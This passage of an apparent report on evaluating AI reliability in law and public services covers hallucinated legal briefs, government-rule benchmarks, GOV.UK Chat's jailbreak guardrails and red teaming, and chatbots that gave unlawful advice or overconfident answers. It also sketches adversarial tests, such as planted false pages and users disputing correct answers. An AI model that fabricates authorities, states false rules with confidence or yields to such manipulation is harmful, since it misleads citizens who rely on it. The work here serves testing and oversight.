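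Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that most of the people caught filing briefs with AI errors had used chatbots. These cases therefore reveal little about specialist tools. *United States v. Farris*, which the Sixth Circuit decided in April 2026, is an exception because it involved Westlaw's CoCounsel. Casetext, which sold CoCounsel before Thomson Reuters bought the company, had advertised in 2023 that the product "does not make up facts". A defence lawyer had a staff member upload court documents to CoCounsel, which drafted his appeal brief, and he then spent six hours adding to the draft. He conceded that AI had produced three quotations that appear in no legal authority, and that his briefs misstated what two real cases had held. The court removed him from the appeal and denied him payment.

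### Why the count is not an error rate

A case appears in Charlotin's list only if AI produced something false, nobody removed it before filing, someone noticed it, a judge wrote about it and Charlotin found the decision. A change at any of these stages changes the count. Suppose people file 100,000 AI-assisted briefs in a year, 2% of them contain an invented case, and courts expose a tenth of those. The list grows by 200. If the number of briefs doubles the next year and the error rate halves, it grows by 200 again, even though the tools are twice as reliable.

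Counts also vary by source. According to UNC Law Library, in early June 2026 Charlotin's list had 1,058 US cases, while Lexis had put its warning about false citations on 889 decisions and Westlaw had put one on 797.

The same caution applies to the recent decline. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He mainly credits better AI models and tools, and he may be right, but part of the decline could reflect cases he has not yet found. The four quarters total 1,390 cases, which leaves 944 from before 2026. Yet the list had only 690 cases in mid-December 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). He probably found many of the older cases later, so the counts for the latest quarters may grow too.

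The kind of error may also be changing. Invented cases are easier to catch than misread ones, so if models stop inventing cases but still misread real ones, the number of errors caught will fall faster than the number of misleading briefs. Misreadings were common among the errors the Stanford audit found in commercial tools, as they were in *CourtReasoner*.

### What outsiders can test

None of this evidence comes from a full adversarial test of a commercial legal tool. LaborBench is an ordinary accuracy test whose questions come from a survey the department compiles for its own purposes. The Stanford audit is mostly a stress test, because the researchers chose difficult questions in advance without knowing which would cause errors. Only its 22 false-premise questions were designed to mislead. Nobody reworded a question until the answer changed, argued with a correct answer or planted a false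 document. The court cases aren't tests, since the lawyers wanted the tools to work.

Restricted access makes adversarial testing difficult. When Magesh and colleagues ran their audit, LexisNexis's terms of use prohibited automated queries, so a person had to paste in each question. Thomson Reuters sold AI-Assisted Research to law firms but did not generally offer it for research or teaching. Tools from newer companies, such as Harvey, were even harder to obtain.

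An adversarial test needs many more queries than an audit. A tester who wrote five rewordings of each of 200 questions, and ran each rewording three times to allow for unstable answers, would need 3,000 queries per product. A script could easily send these to an ordinary model, but pasting them into a chat window at two minutes each would take 100 hours, and lawyers would still have to mark the answers.

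Outside testers can't see exactly which passages the model received, so they often can't tell whether the search or the model caused an error. The product may also change during the test, as Lexis+ AI appeared to do in 2024. Every test question passes through the vendor's system, so the vendor could correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying weakness.

The independent evidence is also narrow. Daniel Ho of Stanford co-wrote the audit and both LaborBench papers, so a single research group produced most of the figures in this area. Courts and agencies could broaden the evidence by asking vendors, before signing a contract, for the right to run automated tests and publish the results.

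## Question sets on government rules and services

Governments publish most of the rules that people ask chatbots about, such as who qualifies for a benefit and when to apply. Testers can therefore turn official web pages into thousands of questions and check the answers against those pages, which is much harder to do for legal research. The question sets below test general-purpose models, not governments' own chatbots. They are mostly accuracy tests, though some contain parts intended to mislead the models.

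### From an official page to a question

*CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, September 2026) contains 4,097 multiple-choice questions from 576 official pages. The team built it in four steps:

1. Three people with public-sector experience chose the pages. They covered Canada, the United States and Australia, with federal, state or provincial, and local government in each. They picked 16 pages for every combination of country, level and one of four subjects: public order and safety, economic affairs, health, and social protection.
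2. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each page and wrote questions with practical consequences, such as who is eligible, what a service costs or when to apply. Each question had eight options, at least one of them correct. The model also copied out the sentences that supported the correct ones.
3. A program checked that those sentences really appeared on the page.
4. Two researchers separately reviewed all 4,354 questions that passed this check, and kept the 94% that both accepted.

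The wrong options make the questions adversarial. The model made some by altering a detail on the page, such as a threshold, a condition, a deadline or the name of an office. Others express misconceptions a reader might plausibly have. For example, according to an Australian page, parents may still get the Child Care Subsidy for a child at secondary school who needs supervision if the child is 13 or under, or is 14 to 18 and has a disability. One of the wrong options is that the child is "aged 13–18 years and needs supervision". A model that has learned only that age and supervision matter could easily choose it.

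Questions about small jurisdictions are also difficult because a city's rules on clearing snow, for example, may appear on only one page, while hundreds of other cities publish similar rules that do not apply there.

The researchers did not select questions that models had already failed, so CIVI is closer to a stress test than to a full adversarial test. The multiple-choice format also gives the model help it would not have in real use, because the right answer is always among the options. But the scoring is strict. A model must choose all the correct options and no others, so random guessing succeeds less than 1% of the time. A reply that misses one of two correct options scores the same as one that is entirely wrong.

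### Ten models and five people

Each model could decide whether to search the web, and could run up to three rounds of searches and retrieve ten pages. The table shows each model's accuracy and how often it searched.

| Model | Correct | Searched on federal questions | Searched on local questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.3% | 41% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 40% | 93% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 68.5% | 19% | 81% |
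| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 99% or more | 99% or more |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.4% | 5% | 28% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 60.2% | 9% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.2% | 42% | 92% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 55.3% | 57% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.1% | 99% or more | 99% or more |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 99% or more | 99% or more |

Five volunteers answered 150 of the questions with a search engine and averaged 92.7%, compared with 77.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same questions. The volunteers came from the researchers' personal networks and had unlimited time, whereas the models had a fixed search budget. The volunteers' average therefore shows how well careful people can do rather than how well a hurried citizen would do.

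Average accuracy across the ten models fell from 65.6% on federal questions to 62.6% on state or provincial ones and 56.7% on local ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that local pages are scarcer in the models' training text. Consistent with this, models that chose when to search did so much more often for local questions. But Claude Haiku 4.5 searched almost every time at every level and still had the largest fall, 22.5 points, so part of the problem is probably finding or using the right local page. GPT-5.4 did slightly better on local questions than on federal ones. Local questions may also be harder for people, but the researchers do not report the volunteers' scores by level.

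The difference between countries was smaller, with averages of 63.4% for the United States, 62.0% for Australia and 59.1% for Canada.

### Finding the cause of an error

To find out why the models failed, Liu and colleagues took every wrong answer and asked the same model again with search turned off, this time supplying the page from which the question came. If the model was still wrong, they concluded that it had misunderstood the page. If it was now right, they looked at the log of its first attempt and sorted the error into one of three groups:

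- The model had never searched (34.5% of errors on average).
- It had searched but had not retrieved the source page (37.6%).
- It had retrieved the page and answered wrongly anyway (about a quarter).

The first two groups make up the 72.1% of failures that the researchers attribute to retrieval. Only 2.3% to 4.8% of each model's errors remained when it had the right page. In one of these, the Child Care Subsidy question, GPT-5.4 stated both age conditions correctly but then chose the false option about children aged 13 to 18 and missed the correct one about children aged 13 or under.

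The researchers contrast retrieval failures with gaps in the models' own knowledge, but a model that answers wrongly without searching has both problems. The number of cases counted as missing the source may also be too high, because it would include those where a model found the same rule on a different official page. Some answers might also have changed on a second attempt even without the source page.

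Still, so few errors remained that an agency would probably gain more from getting the right page to the model than from finding a model that is better at reading it. Searching more often is not enough, since the three models that almost always searched scored 63%, 51% and 45%. On average, letting a model choose its own searches raised accuracy by 10 points over answering from memory, while giving it the top three results for the question as written added less than one point.

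### CitizenQuery-UK

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, February 2026) introduces CitizenQuery-UK, a set of 22,066 questions that models answer without searching. They answer in their own words, as they would for a chatbot user, rather than choosing from eight options.

The team copied 2,781 pages from GOV.UK. A language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, then invented people of different ages, regions, incomes and levels of education, and wrote a question each might ask and an answer based only on the page. The researchers based the style of the questions on posts in online forums such as Reddit to make them sound natural.

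The test scores every reply against these model-written answers, but people reviewed only a sample of 100 pairs. In one of the paper's three printed examples, an employer under 18 asks for help to fund an employee's tax refund. The reference answer says that the money normally takes up to three weeks but "can take up to 10 days" for those who give their bank details. A model that explained the rule clearly could lose marks when scored against an answer like that.

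To score a reply, another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, splits it into separate claims and checks whether the reference answer supports each one. If the reference contains *K* facts and the reply makes *M* claims, *S* of them supported, then

- precision = *S* / *M*
- recall = *S* / *K*, up to a maximum of 1
- score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, if a reply makes 20 claims and a reference with 10 facts supports 15 of them, the reply has a precision of 75%, a recall of 100% and a score of 0.86.

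A model can still raise its score by repeating itself, although Majithia and colleagues chose this formula partly to prevent that. The formula counts supported claims without checking that they cover different facts, so a reply that stated one of ten facts in ten ways could get full marks while leaving out the other nine.

The table shows results for six of the 11 models without worked examples. The last column is the share of replies that a separate program classified as declining to answer.

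| Model | Average score | Median score | Standard deviation | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 1.4% |

The scores are probably too high. Claude 4.5 Haiku made about 17 more claims per reply than the reference answers contained. If a reference has 10 facts, a score of 0.92 would require those facts to support about 23 of the reply's 27 claims. The grader must have counted many restatements of the same fact or accepted claims that were not in the reference. Llama 3.1 8B also graded its own replies, which may have helped it reach third place overall.

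The spread of the scores is more informative than the averages. Half of GPT-5.2's replies scored at least 0.96, but its average was only 0.81. This could happen if about one reply in seven scored close to zero and the rest averaged about 0.94. Users have no way of telling a low-scoring reply from a high-scoring one.

The Open Data Institute, the British organisation that led the work, gives examples of serious errors. In one, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly gave a court order as a requirement for adding a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate, which could send a parent to court unnecessarily. In another, Qwen3-32B's answer to a pregnant woman wrongly listed the Sure Start Maternity Grant as available in Scotland. In the second case the model applied one jurisdiction's rule in another, as models also did in legal research.

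Models almost never declined to answer. The highest rate without worked examples was 1.4%, and the program wrongly classified about 0.7% of ordinary answers as refusals, so most of the measured rates are too low to be informative. The program also counted a reply as declining if it only pointed out a mistaken assumption in the question, although that can be the best response to a false premise. A perfect model would never need to decline, because GOV.UK has the answer to every question in the set, but it is a problem that models with many poor answers rarely expressed doubt.

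When the researchers gave the models three worked examples, six models made fewer claims, and five of those six scored lower. The Open Data Institute takes this as evidence that shorter answers are less accurate. But replies with more supported claims score higher under the formula, so some of the fall could come from the replies' length alone.

### Multiple choice and free answers

The UK Health Security Agency has tested the same models with and without answer options. Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy LLMs?*, had a language model write 8,090 multiple-choice questions from 687 public-health documents. Each question had one right answer and six wrong ones. The models being tested could not search for answers.

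GPT-4.5 answered 92.5% of the questions correctly. Five people with a search engine got 88%, but the researchers had encouraged them to spend no more than two minutes on each question. In CIVI, people with unlimited time beat every model. The two sets cover different subjects, but the time limit probably explains part of the difference, so a claim that a model does better than a person is hard to interpret without knowing how much time the person had.

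The researchers then removed the answer options from 760 of the questions and had GPT-4o-mini grade the replies. GPT-4.5's score fell to 59%, and the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 74%. Without options, a model has to recall the guidance unprompted and can add false advice. The main faults were omitting parts of the guidance or contradicting it. All the models did best on guidance for the general public, who are the least able to spot an error.

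Llama 3.1 8B fell from 81% to 19%, below GPT-4o's 61%. In CitizenQuery-UK, where Llama was the grader, it scored higher than GPT-4o. The sets differ in subject and scoring, but the large reversal is another reason to distrust the rankings in CitizenQuery-UK.

A follow-up, *Healthier LLMs* (Feldman, Harris and colleagues, 2026), let models search the guidance. Search substantially raised multiple-choice accuracy, and some small models with search matched or beat larger ones without it. The best search method put the right section among its top ten results for 99% of the questions, much better than the web searches in CIVI, but the collection had only 5,358 sections and always included the right one. The questions also came from those sections, so they may have shared more wording with the guidance than a real citizen's question would.

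### Admitting ignorance in Dutch

Staff of the City of Amsterdam told researchers they could accept a model that fails to answer, as long as it is honest about its limits. In *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) therefore measured factual accuracy and honesty separately for 31 models.

The honesty test has 530 prompts in Dutch that a model should not simply answer. Some need more recent information than the model has, leave out essential details or call for something it can't produce, such as an image. Others contain a false premise, such as the question of who was the first female prime minister of the Netherlands. The country had never had one when the researchers wrote their paper. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model, named Dries van Agt, a man who was prime minister from 1977 to 1982, and then contradicted itself.

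GPT-5 had the highest accuracy score, 0.76 out of 1, but acknowledged its limits on only 14% of the honesty prompts. GPT-4o scored 0.73 on accuracy and acknowledged its limits on 43%. Four smaller models had lower honesty scores than GPT-5, although Samson and colleagues describe GPT-5 as the least honest model they tested.

On the false-premise prompts alone, GPT-5 scored 32%, whereas in *AdversaRiskQA* it corrected more than 90% of the false statements about law. The Dutch researchers turned reasoning off or down to its lowest setting. This, the language and the type of question may explain some of the difference. An agency that reduces reasoning to save money should repeat any test it relies on at the lower setting.

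The accuracy scores are weak evidence of how well the models know government rules, because they come from Dutch translations of general-knowledge tests. The honesty test is closer to what a public chatbot has to handle.

### Vetted sources or the open web

A public service that adds search has to decide which sources the system may read. Iceland was a good place to test this choice before its referendum of 29 August 2026 on whether to resume talks about joining the European Union (EU). *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) studied Evrópuvefur, a state-funded but editorially independent service that answers questions about the EU.

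The system responded to 287 questions twice, once using about 670 articles by experts and once using the open web. Five social science students with knowledge of European affairs reviewed 449 of the responses. They found that the system addressed the question 91.5% of the time with web search but only 48.5% of the time with the articles, which dated from 2011 to 2013. When the articles did not cover a question, the response usually indicated this. Among the responses that addressed the question, factual accuracy did not differ significantly between the two methods.

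Reviewers objected to at least one source in 35% of the web answers and 6% of the others. These figures are not comparable, because reviewers could reject a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant but could reject an article only as outdated. The web figure is still a concern. Most objections were about trust, often because the source was partisan or an opinion piece, and answers with such sources read just as well as the rest.

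In a separate experiment, adding a list of trusted sites to the model's instructions had little effect, raising those sites' share of citations from 12% to 21%. The system's choice of sources also changed for no obvious reason. The reviewed version never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. In the separate experiment, which used the same model and questions but a different output format, the system cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. A service that changes even a minor setting would need to check again which sources the system cites.

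Vetted sources are the safer choice for rules on benefits or tax, which normally have an official page, if someone keeps the sources up to date. The choice is harder for a referendum debate, because the debate changes faster than any collection of articles can be updated.

### Scores for newer models

The models tested in CIVI and CitizenQuery-UK are older than today's leading ones. A smaller Australian test, *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026), suggests how much difference this makes. Epstein, a general practitioner at Monash University, wrote 142 questions on rules that doctors must follow, such as which medicines the government subsidises and what a doctor may bill. He put them to 28 models, without web search, between July and October 2026.

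GPT-6 Astra got 92.0% right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 86.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in CIVI, got 77.9%. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and Gemini is too large to be due to chance, so CIVI's 78.3% probably understates what the best current systems can do. It isn't possible to say by how much, because the two sets cover different rules and only CIVI allowed searching.

Epstein also asked each question with the relevant rule supplied, much as Liu and colleagues did. Of 791 failures, 684 (86%) were wrong answers that became right once the model had the rule. Another 81 stayed wrong, and in the remaining 26 the model answered correctly at first but wrongly after reading the rule. Epstein supplied the exact clause, so having the model search for the rule would probably help less.

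Newer models still show false certainty. On five questions about immunisation, the official guideline deliberately gives no instruction, and the right reply is to say so. Across all the models, 82% of the answers to these questions gave an instruction anyway. Epstein also found that one of his reference answers did not match the current guideline, and corrected it.

### What the question sets leave out

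None of these tests includes a user who pushes back against a correct answer, or a false page planted for the search to find. The weak sources in the Icelandic study were already on the web, so they don't show what a deliberate attacker could achieve. The sets also don't pair each question with a reworded version, so readers can't calculate robust accuracy from the published scores. Only the Dutch set has a category for false premises, and its results include how often models acknowledged that a premise was false but not how often the same models wrongly disputed true ones.

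CIVI would take fairly little work to turn into an adversarial test, because each altered option is already a false version of a real rule, with the correct source attached. A simulated parent could ask who qualifies for the Child Care Subsidy, receive the right answer, and then insist that any child aged 13 to 18 qualifies if they need supervision. Or the tester could add a page with that false rule to the search results. The existing reference answer would still apply either way.

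## Red teaming and outside checks of government chatbots

The Government Digital Service has reported that GOV.UK Chat was 90% accurate and that it blocked all 508 attacks made on it. These figures come from separate exercises, though people could easily read them together. The accuracy figure describes the chatbot's answers to ordinary users, while the attacks were attempts to make it produce inappropriate content. Outsiders have also checked GOV.UK Chat and the chatbots of New York City and the US federal government, but most of these checks used no more than a few dozen questions.

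### How GOV.UK Chat was developed

The team built its first prototype in July 2023 and tested it in five phases, which the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes. The first three phases took place inside government and included a red teaming exercise, in which officials from several departments tried to break the system. The lead data scientist wrote in reply to a reader that the underlying OpenAI model had resisted these attempts quite well, and that the team had added safeguards against the few that worked. In the last two phases, about a dozen users and then 1,000 invited users tried the chatbot.

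Experts who marked a sample of the answers found them less accurate than GOV.UK requires. They also found a few hallucinations, mostly in replies to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Some users dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

Two larger pilots followed. In the first, 10,136 people put 23,838 questions to a web version. In the second, in autumn 2025, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app over four weeks. By then the chatbot ran on Anthropic's Claude models. The Government Digital Service judged each new version by six criteria:

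- groundedness, meaning that the answer sticks to the GOV.UK pages the search found
- relevance and answer rate, which includes handling out-of-scope questions correctly
- factual accuracy
- factual completeness
- reliability, meaning consistent answers and performance
- reputational safety, meaning a low risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content

*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that the chatbot's accuracy score rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools both contributed to the scores. The team credits its own data scientists and better underlying models for the rise, but does not say how much each contributed. The two scores may cover different questions, because the 2024 pilot was about business and trade, while the 90% score covers all topics.

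The standard was fairly strict. Many of the answers marked inaccurate had addressed only part of the question, so the share containing a false statement may be well below 10%. But the chatbot answers only 88% of in-scope questions. If the 90% covers only the questions it answers, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90). Of every 15,000 such questions, roughly 1,300 would get a flawed answer and 1,800 would get none.

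### What the 508 blocked attempts measure

The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) defines jailbreaking as manipulating a language model into producing inappropriate or harmful content. The team had seen this in internal tests and strengthened the chatbot's guardrails, the filters that check its inputs and outputs.

The developers' documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, describes how the two layers work. Before the chatbot answers, a separate call to a language model checks whether the user's question looks like a jailbreak attempt and returns a pass or a fail. After the chatbot writes an answer, another call checks it against a numbered list of forbidden categories and returns the numbers of any it breaches. The documentation's examples of these categories are personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric, none of which covers a factual error such as a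 wrong tax threshold.

During the two pilots, users made 508 jailbreak attempts, about one for every 52 questions, and the Government Digital Service reports that the guardrails stopped them all. If the attempts were independent, this would put the true success rate below about 0.6%, at the 95% confidence level. But the team does not explain how it identified the attempts. If it counted the questions that failed the input check, the count would include only blocked attempts and miss any that got through. Staff also read conversation logs and may have found some attempts there. The attackers were pilot users, most of whom presumably had little practice at jailbreaking.

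The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI for security risks, and testers in a separate IT security check also attacked the chatbot. The chatbot's official transparency record, the Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, reports that both groups found it resilient overall but warned that some attacks could still succeed. It doesn't give the number of attacks they tried or how many worked. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to the House of Lords on the government's behalf, Lloyd (2026) adds that Anthropic helped with the guardrails and red teaming. She also refers to an "independent evaluation" of the chatbot's effectiveness but doesn't name the evaluator or give any results.

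### Nobody has published an attack on its accuracy

The transparency record lists jailbreaking and inaccurate responses as separate risks. The team addressed jailbreaking by having people attack the system, and inaccuracy by scoring answers across a range of topics with no attacker involved. Some of the red teamers' "adversarial and edge-case inputs" may have drawn out false statements about tax or benefits, but the published accounts don't report how accurate the chatbot remained under attack.

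A pensioner might write, "I know the winter fuel charge only looks at pensions, so my rent doesn't count. Can I keep the money?" The input check ought to let this through, because it is an honest question from someone who has misunderstood the rule. Nothing in a reply confirming the mistake would trigger the output check, so the pensioner could still end up with a bill even if the guardrails stopped every jailbreak.

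False statements may also cause errors later in a conversation. *About GOV.UK Chat*, the official guide for users, says that the chatbot uses earlier messages to interpret each new question, and advises people to clear old chats when they change the subject to get more accurate answers. The developers therefore know that irrelevant history can lower accuracy, but they have not published a test in which the history contains a false claim or a user disputes a correct answer.

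Such a test would need little new software. The team's tool, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, runs a set of questions through the chatbot and compares the answers with expected ones. A developer could add a false remark to each question, keep the expected answer wherever the remark doesn't change it, and run the set again. The share of questions the chatbot got right both times would be its robust accuracy, which readers could compare with the published 90%. Outsiders can't currently run this test because the question sets are not public.

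A test in Singapore separated the kinds of question more clearly. AI Verify Foundation (2025), a body set up by the Singapore government to promote AI testing, describes checks on an insurance company's chatbot that gives driving advice. The testers first asked questions that the chatbot's source document answered directly, to measure accuracy and correct citation under ideal conditions. They then asked driving questions that the document covered only partly or not at all, and looked for hallucinations, refusals and inconsistent answers. Red teaming was a third exercise. GOV.UK Chat would benefit from a published score for the second kind of question, since government guidance on some topics is thin and its developers want it to give a partial answer, or none, in those cases.

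The British cross-government framework *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* sets a baseline of testing for systems that affect the public, but lets each department adapt it to its own needs and technical maturity.

### Outside tests since the launch

The Government Digital Service reported in May 2026 that the chatbot was performing as well with the public as it had in the latest pilot. Independent tests have focused on tax, and at least one found less favourable results.

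The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), whose questions about heating payments and gifts of property appeared earlier, found lower accuracy than the official 90%, but notes that it asked far fewer questions and covered only one subject. Both results could be right, since a chatbot that averages 90% across all topics can do worse on tax, where an answer often depends on several facts about the person. LITRG considers the chatbot useful for directing people to the right guidance but recommends caution in relying on its answers.

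The consumer group Which? also tested the chatbot, using common tax questions from its readers. Both groups asked ordinary questions, so they were testing the chatbot's accuracy rather than trying to mislead it.

A pilot score can also be a poor guide to later performance. The Home Office uses an AI tool to summarise asylum cases. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026), by the British campaign group Open Rights Group, reports that spot checks of the summaries in live use found higher error rates than the pilot had. Officials with subject expertise checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. The tool is for caseworkers, not the public, but the higher error rates are a reason to want regular accuracy figures for GOV.UK Chat, scored in the same way as the pilots.

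### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners follow the city's rules. In March 2024, reporters at The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, asked it the kind of questions its users might ask. It answered that landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, employers could take a share of workers' tips, and shops could refuse cash, all of which are illegal in the city.

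Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online as a pilot, with stronger warnings to check its responses. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut it down.

The reporters asked ordinary questions, without misleading the chatbot or arguing with it. A shop owner could easily have asked the same things and broken the law by following the replies. An agency should therefore fix its results on ordinary questions before it spends much on adversarial ones. The reporters' examples can't show how often MyCity was wrong, but for questions this basic, even a few unlawful answers were good grounds for taking it offline until the city had corrected them.

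### America.gov

President Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 as a single entrance to federal services. For now it is a chatbot that answers from official government sources, according to *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026). It does not yet connect to the agencies' own services. Its developers had help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok.

*US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, compares the chatbot's answers to the same question on consecutive days. When a user asked about widespread fraud in the 2020 election, the first answer was that official assessments had found none large enough to change the outcome. A day later the answer was, "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections." That day the chatbot still contradicted the president's claim that inflation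 under Joe Biden was the worst ever. According to the report, it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information.

Legum is certain that someone censored the chatbot within hours. The evidence supports this view, because the refusal reads like a fixed policy and several people had received direct answers on the first day. But Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, reports that some users got answers while others got refusals, so some of the difference could be normal variation in the chatbot's responses. A tester could settle the matter by asking the question 20 times each day in identical words. If the chatbot answered every time on Tuesday and refused every time on Wednesday, that would rule out chance.

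A refusal contains no false statement, but it makes the service less useful to a citizen who wants to know what federal agencies found.

In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Céline Gounder (2026), a doctor and medical correspondent for CBS News, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and found both right and wrong answers. Its health answers cite agencies that report to the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. A chatbot could accurately repeat an agency page that conflicts with the medical evidence, so the choice of reference answer is important when testing it.

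Thirty-seven questions are too few to estimate an error rate precisely. Even if they had been a random sample of everything people ask, the margin of error would be up to about 16 percentage points either way. A chatbot that answered all 37 correctly could still have a true error rate as high as 8%. Cutting the margin to three points would take more than 1,000 questions.

The questions were also not a random sample, since a journalist has good reason to choose topics on which official advice is disputed. Gounder published on the day AFP noticed the change in political answers, so the version she tested may not have lasted long either. A small test like hers can't rank America.gov against another chatbot, but it is useful for finding particular errors, and one dangerous answer about a vaccine is worth reporting whatever the overall error rate.

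### Election answers in ten US states

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports a much larger outside test, using the kind of question that election offices answer. The test, conducted for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit that studies extremism and disinformation, collected 2,400 answers from six general-purpose chatbots. It included no government chatbots, so its results, like the CitizenQuery-UK scores, are not direct evidence about America.gov or GOV.UK Chat.

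For each of ten states, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary questions about how to vote and five adversarial ones. Current and former election officials helped make the ordinary questions realistic. In June 2026, the researchers asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish, with web search available. Before scoring, they compiled reference answers from official sources, including deadlines, exceptions and pending changes in the law. A language model flagged possible errors in the models' answers, and seven analysts then made the decisions.

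In English, 71% of the answers to the ordinary questions were accurate and complete. Another 16% were incomplete or unclear, and 12% were outdated or false. GPT-5.5 did best, at 89%, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, at 61%. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for election day.

Many errors came from recent changes in the law. In Pennsylvania, a court ruled in 2025 that officials can't reject a postal ballot just because the date on the envelope is missing or wrong. Every model missed this in at least one language. In Arizona, voters have five calendar days after the election to resolve a problem with their signature, but every model except Gemini gave an older deadline of five business days, which could lead a voter to act too late. Since nearly every model made the same mistake, the researchers suspect that up-to-date information was hard to find. In Ohio, by contrast, accuracy varied widely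 between models, from 30% to 83%.

The answers also depended on whether a question asked about a rule directly. Utah asks postal voters for a four-digit identification number, but officials can still count a ballot without one by checking the signature. When the researchers asked about this directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about postal voting, only nine mentioned the four digits, and only four of those explained the alternative. A tester who asked only the direct question would have concluded that the models had little trouble with the rule.

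In Spanish, 55% of answers were accurate and complete, 16 points lower than in English. With 900 answers in each language, that gap is far larger than chance would produce. About ten of the 16 points came from an increase in answers that were broadly right but unclear or missing something a voter needed, such as a deadline or the option of a provisional ballot. The rest came from an increase in outdated or false answers. Every model did worse in Spanish, though GPT-5.5's drop of seven points is small enough that it could be chance. Spanish answers were about as long as English ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. An agency that offers a chatbot in several languages would need to test completeness in each of them.

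The gap between English and Spanish almost disappeared on adversarial questions, which were leading questions built on false or misleading claims about matters such as voting by noncitizens or tampering with voter rolls. The models refuted the claim in 91% of the English answers and 89% of the Spanish ones. They endorsed it in 11 of the 600 answers, and most of the rest took no clear position. Five of the six models failed to refute a claim about ballot harvesting (the collection of other people's postal ballots) in North Carolina.

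The adversarial and ordinary questions cover different topics and were scored differently, so the results do not show that the models are more reliable under attack. An ordinary answer had to be complete, whereas an adversarial one only had to reject the claim. A language model scored the adversarial answers, and analysts checked 5% of them, or about 30. The team did not verify the other facts in those answers, so a reply could refute a myth about voting machines, get a deadline wrong and still pass.

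The false claims were also easy to identify, because journalists had already debunked many of them at length and the models could find those articles. De la Fuente and colleagues call the result a best-case scenario, partly for this reason and partly because no simulated user argued back. A model would find no fact-check of a rumour about one county's polling stations on the morning of an election. The set also does not show whether the models would wrongly reject true claims phrased in the same suspicious tone, such as a report of a real error in a voter roll.

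## What reviews say is missing

Three reviews from early 2026 identify large gaps in how researchers test language models for law and government. The reviews cover legal benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a way of scoring them), methods for checking legal answers, and benchmarks for AI agents in the public sector. None was meant as a survey of adversarial tests of factual reliability, and later studies have partly filled the gaps.

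### Reviews of legal evaluation

In their January 2026 survey of legal benchmarks, Hu and colleagues group benchmarks by whether they measure correct outcomes, sound reasoning or trustworthiness, and examine one well-known benchmark of each kind in detail. They don't explain how they searched for benchmarks, so a reader can't tell whether they overlooked a missing study or left it out deliberately.

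The reviews mainly conclude that researchers have focused on what models can do and neglected whether people can trust them. They write that nobody has systematically evaluated legal hallucination, and that existing tests barely cover privacy or toxicity (abusive or offensive output). For example, the Chinese benchmark LexEval has 14,150 questions, but its privacy tasks mostly test knowledge of privacy law. They don't show whether a model would keep a client's details confidential.

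The claim about hallucination was too strong even in January. Dahl and colleagues had already tested four models on US cases, and Magesh and colleagues had audited commercial research tools. Neither study appears in the survey's tables of benchmarks. But both covered only US law, so it would have been fair to say that nobody had systematically measured legal hallucination across countries.

*Trustworthy Legal Reasoning*, a February 2026 survey, concludes that there is no standard way to measure factual reliability in law. The survey covers "verified generation", meaning systems that check their answers against statutes and cases. It draws on publicly available studies of reasoning, retrieval, verification and evaluation, and acknowledges that its selection reflects the writers' choices.

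The studies in earlier sections support this conclusion. *J&H*, *Legal Research Bench* and the main comparison of poisoning attacks each use a different measure, so nobody could rank systems by comparing figures from one study with figures from another.

The survey does offer a definition that a standard measure could build on. A rule *r* is valid for a question about time *t* and jurisdiction *j* only if

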